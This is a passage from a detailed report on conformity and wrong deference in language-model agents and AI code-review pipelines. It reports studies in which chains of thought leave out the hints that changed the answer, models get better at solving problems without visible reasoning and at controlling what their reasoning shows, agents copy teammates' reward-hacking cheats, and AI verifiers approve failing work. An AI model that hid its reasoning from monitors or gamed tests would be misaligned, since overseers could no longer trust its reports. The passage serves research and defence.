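The majority may also have more influence when agents answer privately. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in discussions among ten agents, three of which kept arguing for a false answer. The other seven gave that answer in 52 per cent of private checks but endorsed it in only 20 per cent of their public messages. When the researchers asked again at the end for each agent's own view, the agents kept 86 per cent of their false answers, so most of those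 answers were not just summaries of the discussion. Pressure to agree in public can't explain this, and persuasion is a better explanation. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because agents had to answer the private question but could avoid taking a position in the discussion.

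## The difference between a model's stated answer and its internal judgement

When Huang and colleagues questioned an agent out of its peers' sight, its private answer was still a stated answer, produced in the same way as its public one. Comparing the two shows how the model's answers vary with the audience, but not what its internal computation represented as correct at the time.

In Asch's experiments, a man could see that line 2 matched the standard but say "line 1" because he expected the others to laugh at him. His judgement and his answer were separate, and some of the men described both in interviews afterwards. If a model "really knew" about a bug in code it approved, something in the model must correspond to seeing the right line, and it isn't obvious what that would be. A tester can estimate the model's judgement from its answer when working alone, the probabilities of the answer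 options, its written reasoning or its internal activations, but each estimate depends on an assumption that can fail.

### The solo answer

The easiest way to estimate a model's internal judgement is to use its solo answer, as most Asch trials do. This assumes that the model still has the same judgement when it reads the peers' answers. But in a design like that of *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the model gives its solo answer in a different run, from a different text, so that answer is only evidence of what the model would have said without peers.

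Asking a person again later in private can help show whether the group persuaded them, because its influence stays with them after they leave. A model restarted with a fresh context has no record of its peers' answers, so it will return to its solo answer whether or not they had persuaded it. The return is therefore not evidence that the model was only complying.

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the discussion in view. After each round, they sent agents a separate question with the last five rounds of messages. The private answers could therefore reflect persuasion, but they could also reflect a tendency to repeat the messages. Before any discussion, 0.2 per cent of the ordinary agents gave the false answer. When one of the ten agents argued for it throughout, 44.8 per cent of the others gave it in private by the end.

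In the same experiment, a model's correct solo answer revealed little about how firmly the model held it. Two of the models knew the same 85 per cent of the facts before the discussions, but one later abandoned 25 per cent of them and the other abandoned 80 per cent.

### The probabilities of the answer options

Researchers can read an open-weight model's answer probabilities, which can change even when its stated answer stays the same. Suppose a model gives "bug" a probability of 99.9 per cent when it reviews alone and 90 per cent after it reads four approvals. It still reports the bug, but the odds have fallen from 999:1 to 9:1, and one more approval might change its answer.

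These figures measure how likely the model is to write each answer next. Treating them as its internal judgement assumes that they also measure its estimate of how likely each answer is to be true. If the probability of "bug" falls to 30 per cent, the peers may have made the model less certain about the code, or the model may represent the bug as clearly as before but be less likely to mention it. A high probability is also a poor sign that a model will keep its answer, as Bellina and colleagues' image experiment showed.

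These probabilities are even less useful after the model has written out its reasoning. Once it has written that the code looks safe, it will give "approve" a probability close to 1, because that answer fits the text it has just written. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage doesn't help much either, since the percentage is another stated answer.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. On a critical trial, a model might write that the code has a bug but that it will defer to the other reviewers, or that their approvals made it look again and change its mind. Taking either explanation at face value assumes that the text describes the process that produced the answer.

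In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

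The professor's hint makes this test very similar to an Asch trial with one peer. If models leave out a peer's influence that often, a tester who reads only the reasoning will miss most wrong deference and will instead find a technical argument for the wrong answer. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may differ in newer ones.

There are reasons to expect written reasoning to become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests frontier models before their release, reports that several of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. One test measured how hard a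 mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

A model that can solve a 40-minute math problem without writing out its reasoning can probably also decide whether to follow four approvals of a short program without doing so. Solving math problems is a different task from weighing colleagues' opinions, but this decision probably takes far less work.

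A model may also control what it writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, found that frontier models were bad at this and considered it reassuring. By December the institute had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, but still struggled to do so in reasoning tens of thousands of words long. As 凤凰网 notes, these tests gave explicit instructions, so they show what models can do, not how often they do it unprompted. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links both trends to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write.

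Written reasoning is still useful, but it is better evidence of what it includes than of what it leaves out. If a model correctly explains the bug and then approves the code because everyone else did, it had the right answer available. If the reasoning never mentions the peers, they may still have influenced the answer. A tester can also edit the reasoning, for example by deleting every sentence about the bug, and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the deleted sentences probably did little to produce it.

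### When an audit counts the wrong thing

An auditor can also miss a bias by counting the wrong behaviour. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) simulated populations of 20 agents running on one of six open-weight models. At each of 500 turns, one agent chose how to treat another picked at random. It could compliment the other agent, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon, both meaningless names.

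When the prompts showed these labels, agents of all six models treated their own group better by directing more of their friendly actions towards it. Criticism and gossip did not increase, so a count of the agents' actions would not have revealed this bias. Agents running on Qwen3, the most biased model, chose the neutral action about 30 percentage points more often towards outsiders than towards their own group.

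The trust bias that Lee reports is a difference in scores that the simulation calculated from the agents' actions, starting at 0.5 for every pair. After 500 turns, the average score was 0.014 to 0.100 higher within groups than between them, depending on the model. Lee didn't measure activations, so the experiment is no evidence that the agents concealed a judgement. A behavioural audit that compared how agents treated each group would have found the bias.

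An AI reviewer's overall approval rate could likewise stay the same while the reviewer starts to favour its own model family. Suppose it approves 80 per cent of the code it receives, both before and after the prompt starts to say which AI system wrote it. After the change, it might approve 90 per cent of the code from its own family and 70 per cent of an equal amount from others. Comparing these two rates is much easier than examining the reviewer's activations, so a tester should try it first.

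Lee also repeated the simulation and recorded a reason for each action. The group names appeared in under 1.1 per cent of the reasons when the labels were hidden and in 7 to 31 per cent when they were visible, depending on the model. Lee concludes that the agents deliberately took groups into account. This is too strong, since a reason can mention a label that had no effect on the action. Even when the labels were visible, most reasons didn't mention the groups, although the labels had changed how agents treated one another. Many of those actions would have been the same without labels, so we can't tell how many of the reasons left out a label that influenced the action.

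### How to train a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict one fact, such as whether the program in the prompt contains a bug, from a language model's internal activations. Activations are the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer of the model produces, one list for every word or word fragment in the text. Each layer works on the output of the one before, and a final step turns the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. Training a probe requires access to the activations, which companies that host frontier models don't normally give to outsiders.

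A common kind of probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The term w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If p is above one half, the probe reads "bug". For the code reviewer, a tester would proceed as follows:

1. Collect a few thousand short programs, half of them with a planted bug, that the target model reliably judges correctly when it works alone. Set some aside for testing, and keep different versions of the same program together.
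2. Ask the model about each program without peers. Vary at random whether option A means "bug" or "no bug", so that the probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to write.
3. Record the activations at every layer for the last word fragment before the answer.
4. For each layer, use the training programs to find the values of w and b that best separate programs with a bug from those without.
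5. Choose the layer whose probe does best on some of the programs set aside. Measure its error rate on the rest, and make no further changes to it.
6. Show the model those remaining programs with a unanimous wrong majority, record the activations at the same place and apply the probe.

The third step records activations at the end of the prompt because activations recorded earlier may not reflect the peers' answers. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations for a word depend only on that word and the text before it. If the prompt shows the program before the peers' answers, the activations for the program will be identical with and without peers. A probe applied there would output "bug" on every critical trial where it had output "bug" in the solo trial, even if the peers' answers had completely changed the model's judgement.

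Adding peers also makes the prompt different from those the probe was trained on, which alone can cause errors. The tester should therefore remeasure the probe's error rate with peers who all say they are unsure.

### What the readings can mean

Suppose the model approves 27 buggy programs after a wrong majority has approved them, and that the probe is right 90 per cent of the time when the peers say they are unsure. If the model's judgement had changed in all 27 cases, the probe should still read "bug" in about three of them by mistake. If it had changed in none, the probe should read "bug" in about 24. Say that it does so in 18. If s is the number of cases in which the judgement stayed correct, then

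0.9s + 0.1(27 − s) = 18,

which gives an s of about 19. With only 27 cases this is a rough figure, and it assumes that the probe makes as many errors under a wrong majority as it does with unsure peers.

A model that gives a wrong answer while the probe reads "bug" is the closest equivalent to Asch's subject who saw the right line and named another. But the probe shows only that information about the bug is present in the activations, and the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, the tester can push the activations during a trial in the direction that the probe associates with "bug". If the model then reports the bug more often than it does after an equally large push in a random direction, the information probably affects its answers.

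Even then, the reading wouldn't explain why the model approved the code. The model might have been responding to an audience, or just repeating a word that appeared four times in its prompt. Comparing probe readings between public and private answers would help. If the model approves more buggy code when told that its peers will see its answer, but the readings stay the same, the audience is probably affecting what the model reports and not how it judges the code.

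When the internal reading changes along with the answer, the model was probably persuaded. It now represents the code as safe, like a subject who had come to believe the group. Whether it was right to change its judgement depends on what the prompt said about the peers. The reading can also change while the answer stays correct, much as several of Asch's subjects thought the group was probably right but still reported what they saw.

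### Whether the probe reads the model's judgement

The probe's reading can change even if the peers haven't persuaded the model. The probe may have learned to detect talk of bugs anywhere in the prompt, and so respond directly to the peers' words, or it may detect the answer that the model is about to give. The reading can also stay at "bug" after the model's judgement has changed, if the probe detects some feature of buggy code, such as its length. The table gives a control for each possibility.

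| Control | Result if the probe reads the model's judgement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The peers give the same answers about a different program | The reading hardly changes | It moves towards the peers' answers, so the probe is reading their words |
| The prompt tells the model to state the opposite of what it concludes | The answer changes and the reading does not | The reading follows the answer, so the probe detects what the model is about to say |
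| The model works alone on programs that it reliably misjudges | The reading matches the model's mistake | It matches the truth, so the probe detects features of the code that the model doesn't use |
| The same kind of classifier sees only simple features, such as program length | It does much worse than the probe | It does nearly as well, so the bugs are too easy to spot from superficial features |
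| The tester trains a probe on labels assigned at random | It does no better than chance on new programs | It does better, so versions of the same program have probably ended up in both training and testing |

The instruction to state the opposite is particularly useful because it creates a known difference between judgement and answer. If a probe can't detect this difference, it won't detect one caused by peers. The results may also vary between layers. The activations in the last few layers have to determine the next word, so a probe there is likely to follow the stated answer. If the probe's reading stays correct in the middle layers and changes only near the end, the tester should use the middle layers for the Asch trial.

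The model judges all the training programs correctly, so the labels "the program has a bug" and "the model judges that it has a bug" always match on them. The reliably misjudged programs are needed to tell the two labels apart, because the labels differ only where the model is wrong.

A tester also has to repeat the procedure for each model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy (excessive agreement with a user) about facts with sycophancy about opinions. The two had similar internal representations in Gemma-3-12B-IT but more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe that works for disagreements about facts may therefore fail for disagreements about severity ratings, and this may be a bigger problem in some models than in others.

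### Where the right answer disappears

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the layers at which a wrong opinion changes a model's answer. The opinion came from one user, not a group. Seven open-weight models, most with about seven or eight billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after the user had endorsed a wrong option by saying something like "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and the most resistant model did so 46.6 per cent of the time.

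They then examined two of the models with a method called the logit lens, which needs no training. It takes the activations from an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step to them, as if the network had ended there. This gives each option a score, l. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the lowest of the four options gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min).

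In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers, whether or not the user had given an opinion. The two conditions separated between layers 16 and 19. The right answer pulled ahead when the model worked alone, while the user's answer pulled ahead when the user had given an opinion. In the second condition, the right answer did not build up a strong lead at any layer.

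In Wang and colleagues' curves, the user's opinion seems to stop the right answer from emerging at all. The closest human parallel would be Asch's few subjects who seemed unaware of having yielded and insisted that the wrong line had looked right. Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of what the model has learned, but that description fits their curves less well. An override suggests that the model first settles on the right answer and then drops it, like a subject who sees the right line and names another.

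The logit lens can't settle which description is correct. It detects information only in the form the final step uses, and an earlier layer might represent the right answer in another form, which a probe trained on that layer could find. The curves are also averages over many questions. If the model briefly favoured the right answer on a third of them and never on the rest, the average would show no strong preference. The rescaling also hides the size of the lead, because the top option scores 1 whether it is far ahead or barely ahead.

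Wang and colleagues tested for cause and effect by swapping activations between runs. Putting activations from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47 per cent. They conclude that the late layers produce the sycophancy. But they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last. Only the final step follows that layer, so replacing its activations is close to replacing the answer itself. Swapping at layers 16 to 19, where the curves separate, would be a much better test of where the change begins.

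These results may not carry over to groups of peers. Models agreed with an opinion 13.6 per cent more often on average when the user expressed it in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to someone else, as it always does with scripted peers. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert also made almost no difference, whereas Hu and Qu's models followed a panel of expert professors more than other speakers. Agreeing with a user and following peers may therefore work differently inside a model.

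### Comparing two kinds of influence

Bito and colleagues did study peers, and asked whether normative and informational influence look different inside Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in their fruit vote. To represent normative influence, they recorded the activations at each layer just before the model voted, first with a named ballot and then with a secret one, and subtracted one list from the other. The result is a vector, a list of numbers with a direction and a length, that shows how the sentence about the ballot changed the activations. To represent informational influence, they calculated a second vector in the same way for the sentence about whether the peers had seen the room.

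They compared the two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so a tiny change in the activations and a huge one can have a similarity of 1.

The similarity was negative up to about layer 25, so the two sentences changed the activations in somewhat opposed directions. It rose quickly in the last five layers. Bito and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of influence may be represented differently in the earlier layers, and that the later rise comes from the shared process of producing a vote. They describe the analysis as ongoing.

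The negative similarity is weak evidence for two kinds of influence. One sentence is about a named ballot and the other is about what the peers in the room know, and they appear in different parts of the prompt. Any two sentences on different subjects should change the activations in different ways, even if neither is related to conformity. A useful comparison would include several wordings of each sentence. If normative influence has its own representation, the vectors for the ballot wordings should resemble one another much more than they resemble the vectors for the peers' knowledge. Sentences that don't affect the vote, such as one about the date of the meeting, would show how similar two unrelated changes normally are.

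The vectors also compare different prompts. They don't compare runs in which the model followed its peers with runs in which it kept to its own preference, and with the named ballot there were no runs of the second kind. The rise near the end may only reflect that both sentences made the same vote more likely. The cosine similarities show that the two sentences affected the activations differently, but they can't identify either effect as social pressure or persuasion.

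### Whether there is a judgement to give up

All this assumes that the model has a judgement that its answer could contradict, and it may not have one. A person in Asch's experiment looks at the lines before anyone speaks, whereas a model receives the question and the peers' answers as a single text and produces one answer. A different text might have led to a different answer, but that doesn't mean the model held that other answer and kept it back. Ordinary variation in models' answers supports this objection, since a model that answers "bug" in 60 runs out of 100 has no obvious verdict to contradict. Wang and colleagues' curves also support it, since no strong preference for the right answer forms in them once the user has given an opinion.

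Using only questions on which the model's solo answer is stable makes it more reasonable to speak of the model's judgement, but it can't show that the model represented a bug at the moment it approved the code. If the model, working alone, reports the same bug in 100 runs out of 100, with many wordings and both orders of the options, it seems fair to say that it judges the code to be faulty. People also often work out what they think only when someone asks them, and we still say that they have opinions. But "judgement" in this sense means only what the model would say if it were alone.

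A better reply relies on the order in which models process text. If the prompt gives the program and the question before the peers' answers, the model processes both without any influence from the peers. Activations at the end of the question therefore can't measure the peers' effect, but a probe there can show whether the model had already represented the bug. If it had, and a second probe at the end of the prompt still indicates a bug when the model approves the code, the objection is much weaker for that program. This argument still requires the controls in the table and evidence that changing the representation changes the answer. Failing to find the bug at the earlier point would prove less, because the model might not reach a verdict until it has to give one.

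The objection therefore shows that a model's solo answer alone isn't enough to infer a hidden judgement. It doesn't show that models never have one, and the result may differ from question to question. Different layers may also represent different answers, and reporting each layer's answer would then be more accurate than choosing one as the model's real opinion.

If a model reasons in writing, the tester can track its judgement as it forms by stopping the reasoning after each paragraph and asking for an immediate answer. If the model answers "bug" after each of the first four paragraphs and "no bug" after the fifth, in which it considers the other reviewers' approvals, it reached a verdict and then abandoned it. If it answers "no bug" from the first paragraph on, although it reliably finds the bug when it works alone, the approvals probably affected its answer before it wrote anything.

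## Running the test in a review pipeline and reducing wrong deference

A company can run an Asch trial on its own review pipeline to find out whether other reviewers' approvals make a model miss bugs, without looking inside the model. Most published trials are quizzes, though, and reviews differ from quizzes in ways that affect the trial's design.

### From a quiz to a review

Most of the work that reaches a reviewer is sound. Suppose one code change in 20 contains a fault, and a reviewer working alone catches 80 per cent of faults but also flags 10 per cent of sound changes. Among 1,000 changes, it will flag 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 30 per cent of its flags are right. If an equally good reviewer has independently approved a change, the chance that a flag on it is right falls to about 9 per cent. After four independent approvals, the chance is about one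 in 1,000. A reviewer that drops an ordinary objection after reading four approvals may therefore be right to defer.

To measure wrong deference, the tester should use only faults that the target model reliably finds and correctly explains when it works alone. Every condition should also give the same information about how common faults are, because it affects models' judgements. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI reviewers for the probability that a patch (a proposed change to a program) would fail its tests. Telling them that 10 per cent rather than 50 per cent of patches fail lowered their estimates by 9 to 24 percentage points.

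Mistakes also have unequal costs. A false alarm takes up an engineer's time, while a missed fault may reach customers. If approving a faulty change costs A and rejecting a sound one costs R, the standard rule is to reject when the probability of a fault is at least

R / (A + R).

If a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are equally harmful, the model should reject a change when it estimates the risk of a fault at more than 50 per cent. If a wrong approval is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 9.1 per cent. Suppose four approvals from other reviewers lower the model's estimate from 20 to 5 per cent. With the 50 per cent threshold, it approves the change either way, and a tester who records only verdicts sees no deference. With the 9.1 per cent threshold, the approvals turn a rejection into an approval. The tester should therefore ask for a risk estimate as well as a verdict.

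It is safer to leave costs out of the prompt and apply the threshold in software, because stating them in the prompt can distort the estimate. When Kudum and colleagues replaced equal costs with costs of ten to one, the reported probabilities changed by 14 to 17 points on average, although the patch and the evidence were the same. Some of this change was ordinary variation between repeated answers to the same prompt, which may account for all of it in one of the four reviewers. But every reviewer's decisions under the high-cost prompt were worse than rejecting every patch would have been. Applying the threshold in software also lets the tester see which decisions the same answers would lead to under several different costs.

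A reviewer may also have far more to read than a quiz contestant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of agents on long tasks. In 72 per cent of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A model that reads four approvals might open fewer files and so never see the bug. This is still harmful, but it differs from finding the bug and then deferring to the approvals. Logging which files the model opens and which tests it runs will help distinguish the two.

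Finally, reviewers usually explain their verdicts. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* tested 23 open-weight models on a broad multiple-choice test. When four peers stated only a wrong answer, the models changed 22.8 per cent of their right answers. This rose to 24.9 per cent when the peers added a one-line reason, but fell to 18.6 per cent when they expressed certainty. A review comment that cites particular lines of code may have more influence than a one-line reason.

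### A trial with planted faults

The trial needs pairs of programs, one with a fault and one with it fixed. Real bugs from the company's own records are better than invented ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on code that describes computer chips, reports that artificial faults hid how often the reviewers missed bugs. Private records also reduce the risk that the model saw the fix during training.

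The target model reviews both versions of each program under three conditions, starting afresh each time.

| Version | No peers | Four peers approve | Four peers flag the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | How often the model finds the fault alone | Wrong deference to approvals | Whether the peers help it find faults it missed |
| Fixed | How often it flags sound code alone | Whether the peers help it drop false alarms | Wrong deference to flags |

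On the fixed version, the peers claim the fault is still there. The tester should count a fault as found only if the review identifies that specific fault. Otherwise a model that reports a fault in every program would get a perfect score on the faulty ones.

The arm without peers is essential because reviewers' ordinary error rates differ widely. The chip reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. In *TeamBench* (2026), one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third verified the result. When the verifiers gave a verdict on failing work, they accepted it 49.4 per cent of the time, and some approved it without inspecting the evidence. A tester who ran only the arm with approvals could mistake this carelessness for deference.

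The closest published experiment used notes from a software tool instead of peers' verdicts. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to judge functions with real security flaws and their repaired versions. Some of the tool's notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that a check in the repaired code was missing or inadequate. A model could refute either kind of false note by reading the function.

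False assurances did more harm than false alarms. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of the flawed functions when given true notes about the relevant operations and 64 per cent when given false assurances. Four of seven newer models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on the repaired functions, and they raised deepseek-chat's from 67 to 79 per cent because the model looked for the check and found it.

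Liu and Gao then asked deepseek-chat to verify each note separately. It refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. When asked only to judge the functions, it had disputed false alarms in 80 per cent of its answers and false assurances in 28 per cent. The model could evidently refute most of the false assurances but often didn't unless asked to check them. Some of the gap may exist because it is harder to show that a check is absent everywhere than to find one that exists.

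If peers have the same effect as the tool, wrong approvals will mislead a reviewer more than wrong flags will. Peers might have a different effect, because a model may have better reason to trust a program that analyses code mechanically than to trust another model. The results of the two arms also depend on how the model reviews code alone. If it already flags nearly all code, there are few sound programs on which wrong flags could change its verdict.

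### How copying weakens a panel

The trial measures how one reviewer responds to approvals, but the company needs to know how that affects the whole pipeline. Take a panel of five reviewers who each catch a fault 80 per cent of the time, with the majority deciding. If they judge independently, the chance that at least three catch it is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

Now suppose that each of the last four copies the first reviewer's verdict half the time and otherwise judges alone. If the first catches the fault, each of the others reports it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The panel needs two more votes, and gets them 99.6 per cent of the time. If the first misses the fault, each of the others reports it with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The panel then needs three votes out of four, and gets them only 17.9 per cent of the time. Overall, it catches the fault with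 probability

0.8 × 0.996 + 0.2 × 0.179 = 0.833.

The table also gives results for sound changes, assuming each reviewer working alone flags 10 per cent of them. The last row gives the total penalty for mistakes in 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, with ten units for each wrong approval and one for each wrong rejection.

| | One reviewer | Five independent reviewers | Five reviewers with copying |
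|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught (per cent) | 80 | 94.2 | 83.3 |
| Sound changes rejected (per cent) | 10 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| Faults that everyone approves (per cent) | 20 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| Cost of mistakes | 195 | 37 | 156 |

Copying removes three-quarters of the savings that the four extra reviewers would have brought. It also makes unanimous approval much less reassuring, because one unanimously approved change in 540 is faulty, compared with about one in 35,000 if the reviewers were independent.

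These figures assume that reviewers who don't copy make unrelated mistakes, but AI reviewers' mistakes are correlated. The nine models in Kohli's panel never saw one another's answers, yet their votes were worth only about two independent ones. Removing one model raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The 94.2 per cent figure is therefore optimistic even for reviewers who work separately.

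A high rate of wrong deference does little damage if wrong majorities are rare. The first four reviewers would all miss the same fault only 0.16 per cent of the time if they worked independently, but 4.3 per cent of the time with copying. So deference helps create the wrong majorities that the next reviewer may defer to.

### An agent that decides after hearing its peers

In some pipelines, one agent reads all the reviews and makes the decision. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with questions about social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools, all of which had known answers. The deciding agent received answers and reasons from five peers in random order, with instructions to integrate them into a final decision. Between zero and five of the peers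 had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer, and the rest tried to answer correctly.

Most of the six models coped with one or two adversaries, but accuracy collapsed with three. With five adversaries, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time. Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness when a reasoning model made the decision.

Each adversary replaced an honest peer, so the third one turned a right majority into a wrong one. A simple vote count would have failed at the same point. The instruction to integrate the peers' answers may have encouraged the agent to give them weight. Because the adversaries always gave reasons, the experiment can't separate the influence of their numbers from that of their arguments. It still shows that letting an agent weigh the arguments doesn't reliably protect a pipeline from a wrong majority, even when the agent can see the question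 and could work out the answer itself.

Ko and colleagues found that lengthening a single adversary's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered accuracy on most tasks. Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten percentage points on bias questions where the text contained enough information to settle the answer. More capable adversaries also lowered accuracy more. In a review pipeline, a long and fluent approval could therefore outweigh a short report that correctly identifies a bug. Requiring all reviewers to use the same short format would remove the advantage of length, but it might also remove details that the deciding agent needs.

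The adversaries in this experiment were coordinated, as they might be if someone had compromised several reviewers. Honest reviewers who miss a bug don't usually all argue for the same false conclusion, so the collapse at three adversaries is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary pipeline will fail.

### Copying what peers do

Agents can also copy one another's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write special code to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

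Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. Agents working alone broke the rule 7 per cent of the time. In teams, they could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

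Copying a cheat differs from deferring on a judgement because it doesn't require a false belief. An agent can know that the test is wrong and that the rules prohibit the cheat, and use it anyway. It is choosing what to do, whereas a reviewer in an Asch trial is reporting whether something is true. The peers also provide different information in the two cases. Four approvals are evidence that the code is sound, while an accepted cheat is evidence that the grader lets cheats through and an example of how to write one.

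Vaid considers both explanations, calling the first permission and the second method. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent, which supports the permission explanation. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which suggests that the method was useful to them even without approval. In an Asch trial, by contrast, a model that had trusted its peers would have no reason to follow them if the prompt revealed that their answer was wrong.

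Some agents cheated without seeing any teammate's work. When single agents read that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Vaid interprets the accepted label as a group norm, but an agent could also treat it simply as information about the grading.

Vaid's experiment shows that cheating can spread even when a reviewer rejects it. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the shared file also cheated. A reviewer could therefore do perfectly in an Asch trial while the agents whose work it checks learn to cheat from the submissions it has rejected. Removing rejected work from the shared file might help, but Vaid did not test this. A warning from an honest teammate worked well only if nobody had accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents copied the cheat when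 it was unmarked, compared with 82 per cent when it had been accepted.

Agents in the experiments copied other agents' cheats in 48 of 84 cases, but copied the experimenters' cheats in only 11 of 84. In the trial with planted faults, approvals that a tester invents may likewise have too little influence, so it would be better to use approvals that AI reviewers actually wrote when they missed the bug.

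### Recording verdicts before exposure

The simplest way to prevent wrong deference is to use an independent panel, whose members record their verdicts before they see anyone else's. In the worked example, this raises the share of faults caught from 83.3 to 94.2 per cent. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also supports hiding running totals. In all 13 models it tested, agents that saw others' current recommendations made significantly different recommendations from those they made independently.

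Writing a verdict first is much less useful if the reviewer can change it later. Qu and colleagues' models could see their own first answers and still gave up most of the right ones when all six peers were wrong. Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat judge each function before it read the tool's notes. When the notes gave false assurances, this raised accuracy by only five points, which could be chance, although it helped the model use true notes.

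Counting only first verdicts prevents reviewers from correcting one another. A reviewer that missed a bug might recognize it immediately if another reviewer pointed to the line. A company could keep the first verdicts and still allow a discussion in which reviewers may add flags but can't remove one without an independent check. However, it shouldn't let every flag block a change. If a flag from any one of the five independent reviewers sent a change to an engineer, almost no faults would get through, but the engineer would also have to examine 41 per cent of the sound changes.

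### Hiding the peers' identities

Removing names and labels prevents a model from favouring its own group. But the models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* also followed wrong majorities that had no labels, so hiding identities is only a partial remedy.

Job titles can also mislead models. When the six peers in Qu and colleagues' test disagreed, the share of right answers that models abandoned rose by five percentage points if one peer had a title such as "team leader". The rise was only two points when all six agreed on a wrong answer. The researchers also report that models follow titled peers more as their number grows, but in that test each extra titled peer also moved a vote to the titled side, so the increase may be an effect of majority size.

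Hiding identities also hides how accurate and independent a reviewer's peers are, which the reviewer needs to know to defer sensibly. A company can replace names and titles with each reviewer's measured accuracy and a note on which reviewers share a model. It could also have software weight the reviews by accuracy and independence, and show the reviewers nothing about their peers.

### Reflection prompts

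Another remedy is to ask the model to think again before it settles on an answer. Qu and colleagues did this after the model had seen its peers' answers. With this request, a unanimous wrong group turned 41.2 per cent of right answers into wrong ones, down from 63.9 per cent. But a unanimous right group also corrected fewer wrong answers, 33.4 per cent instead of 52.7 per cent. The models mostly went back to their first answers, whether or not those had been right.

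Reflection saved about 23 of every 100 right answers that faced a wrong group, but it lost about 19 corrections for every 100 wrong answers that faced a right group. It therefore increases accuracy only if right reviewers face unanimous wrong groups at least 0.85 times as often as wrong reviewers face unanimous right groups. If five independent reviewers each catch 80 per cent of faults, it is 64 times as common for only one of them to miss a fault as for only one to catch it. Shared errors make this ratio smaller, but reflection could still easily reduce accuracy overall.

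*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* found the same trade-off in its 23 models. The table shows changes in percentage points on the paper's broad multiple-choice test, compared with using no remedy.

| Remedy | Right answers kept when the peers are wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the peers are right |
|---|---|---|
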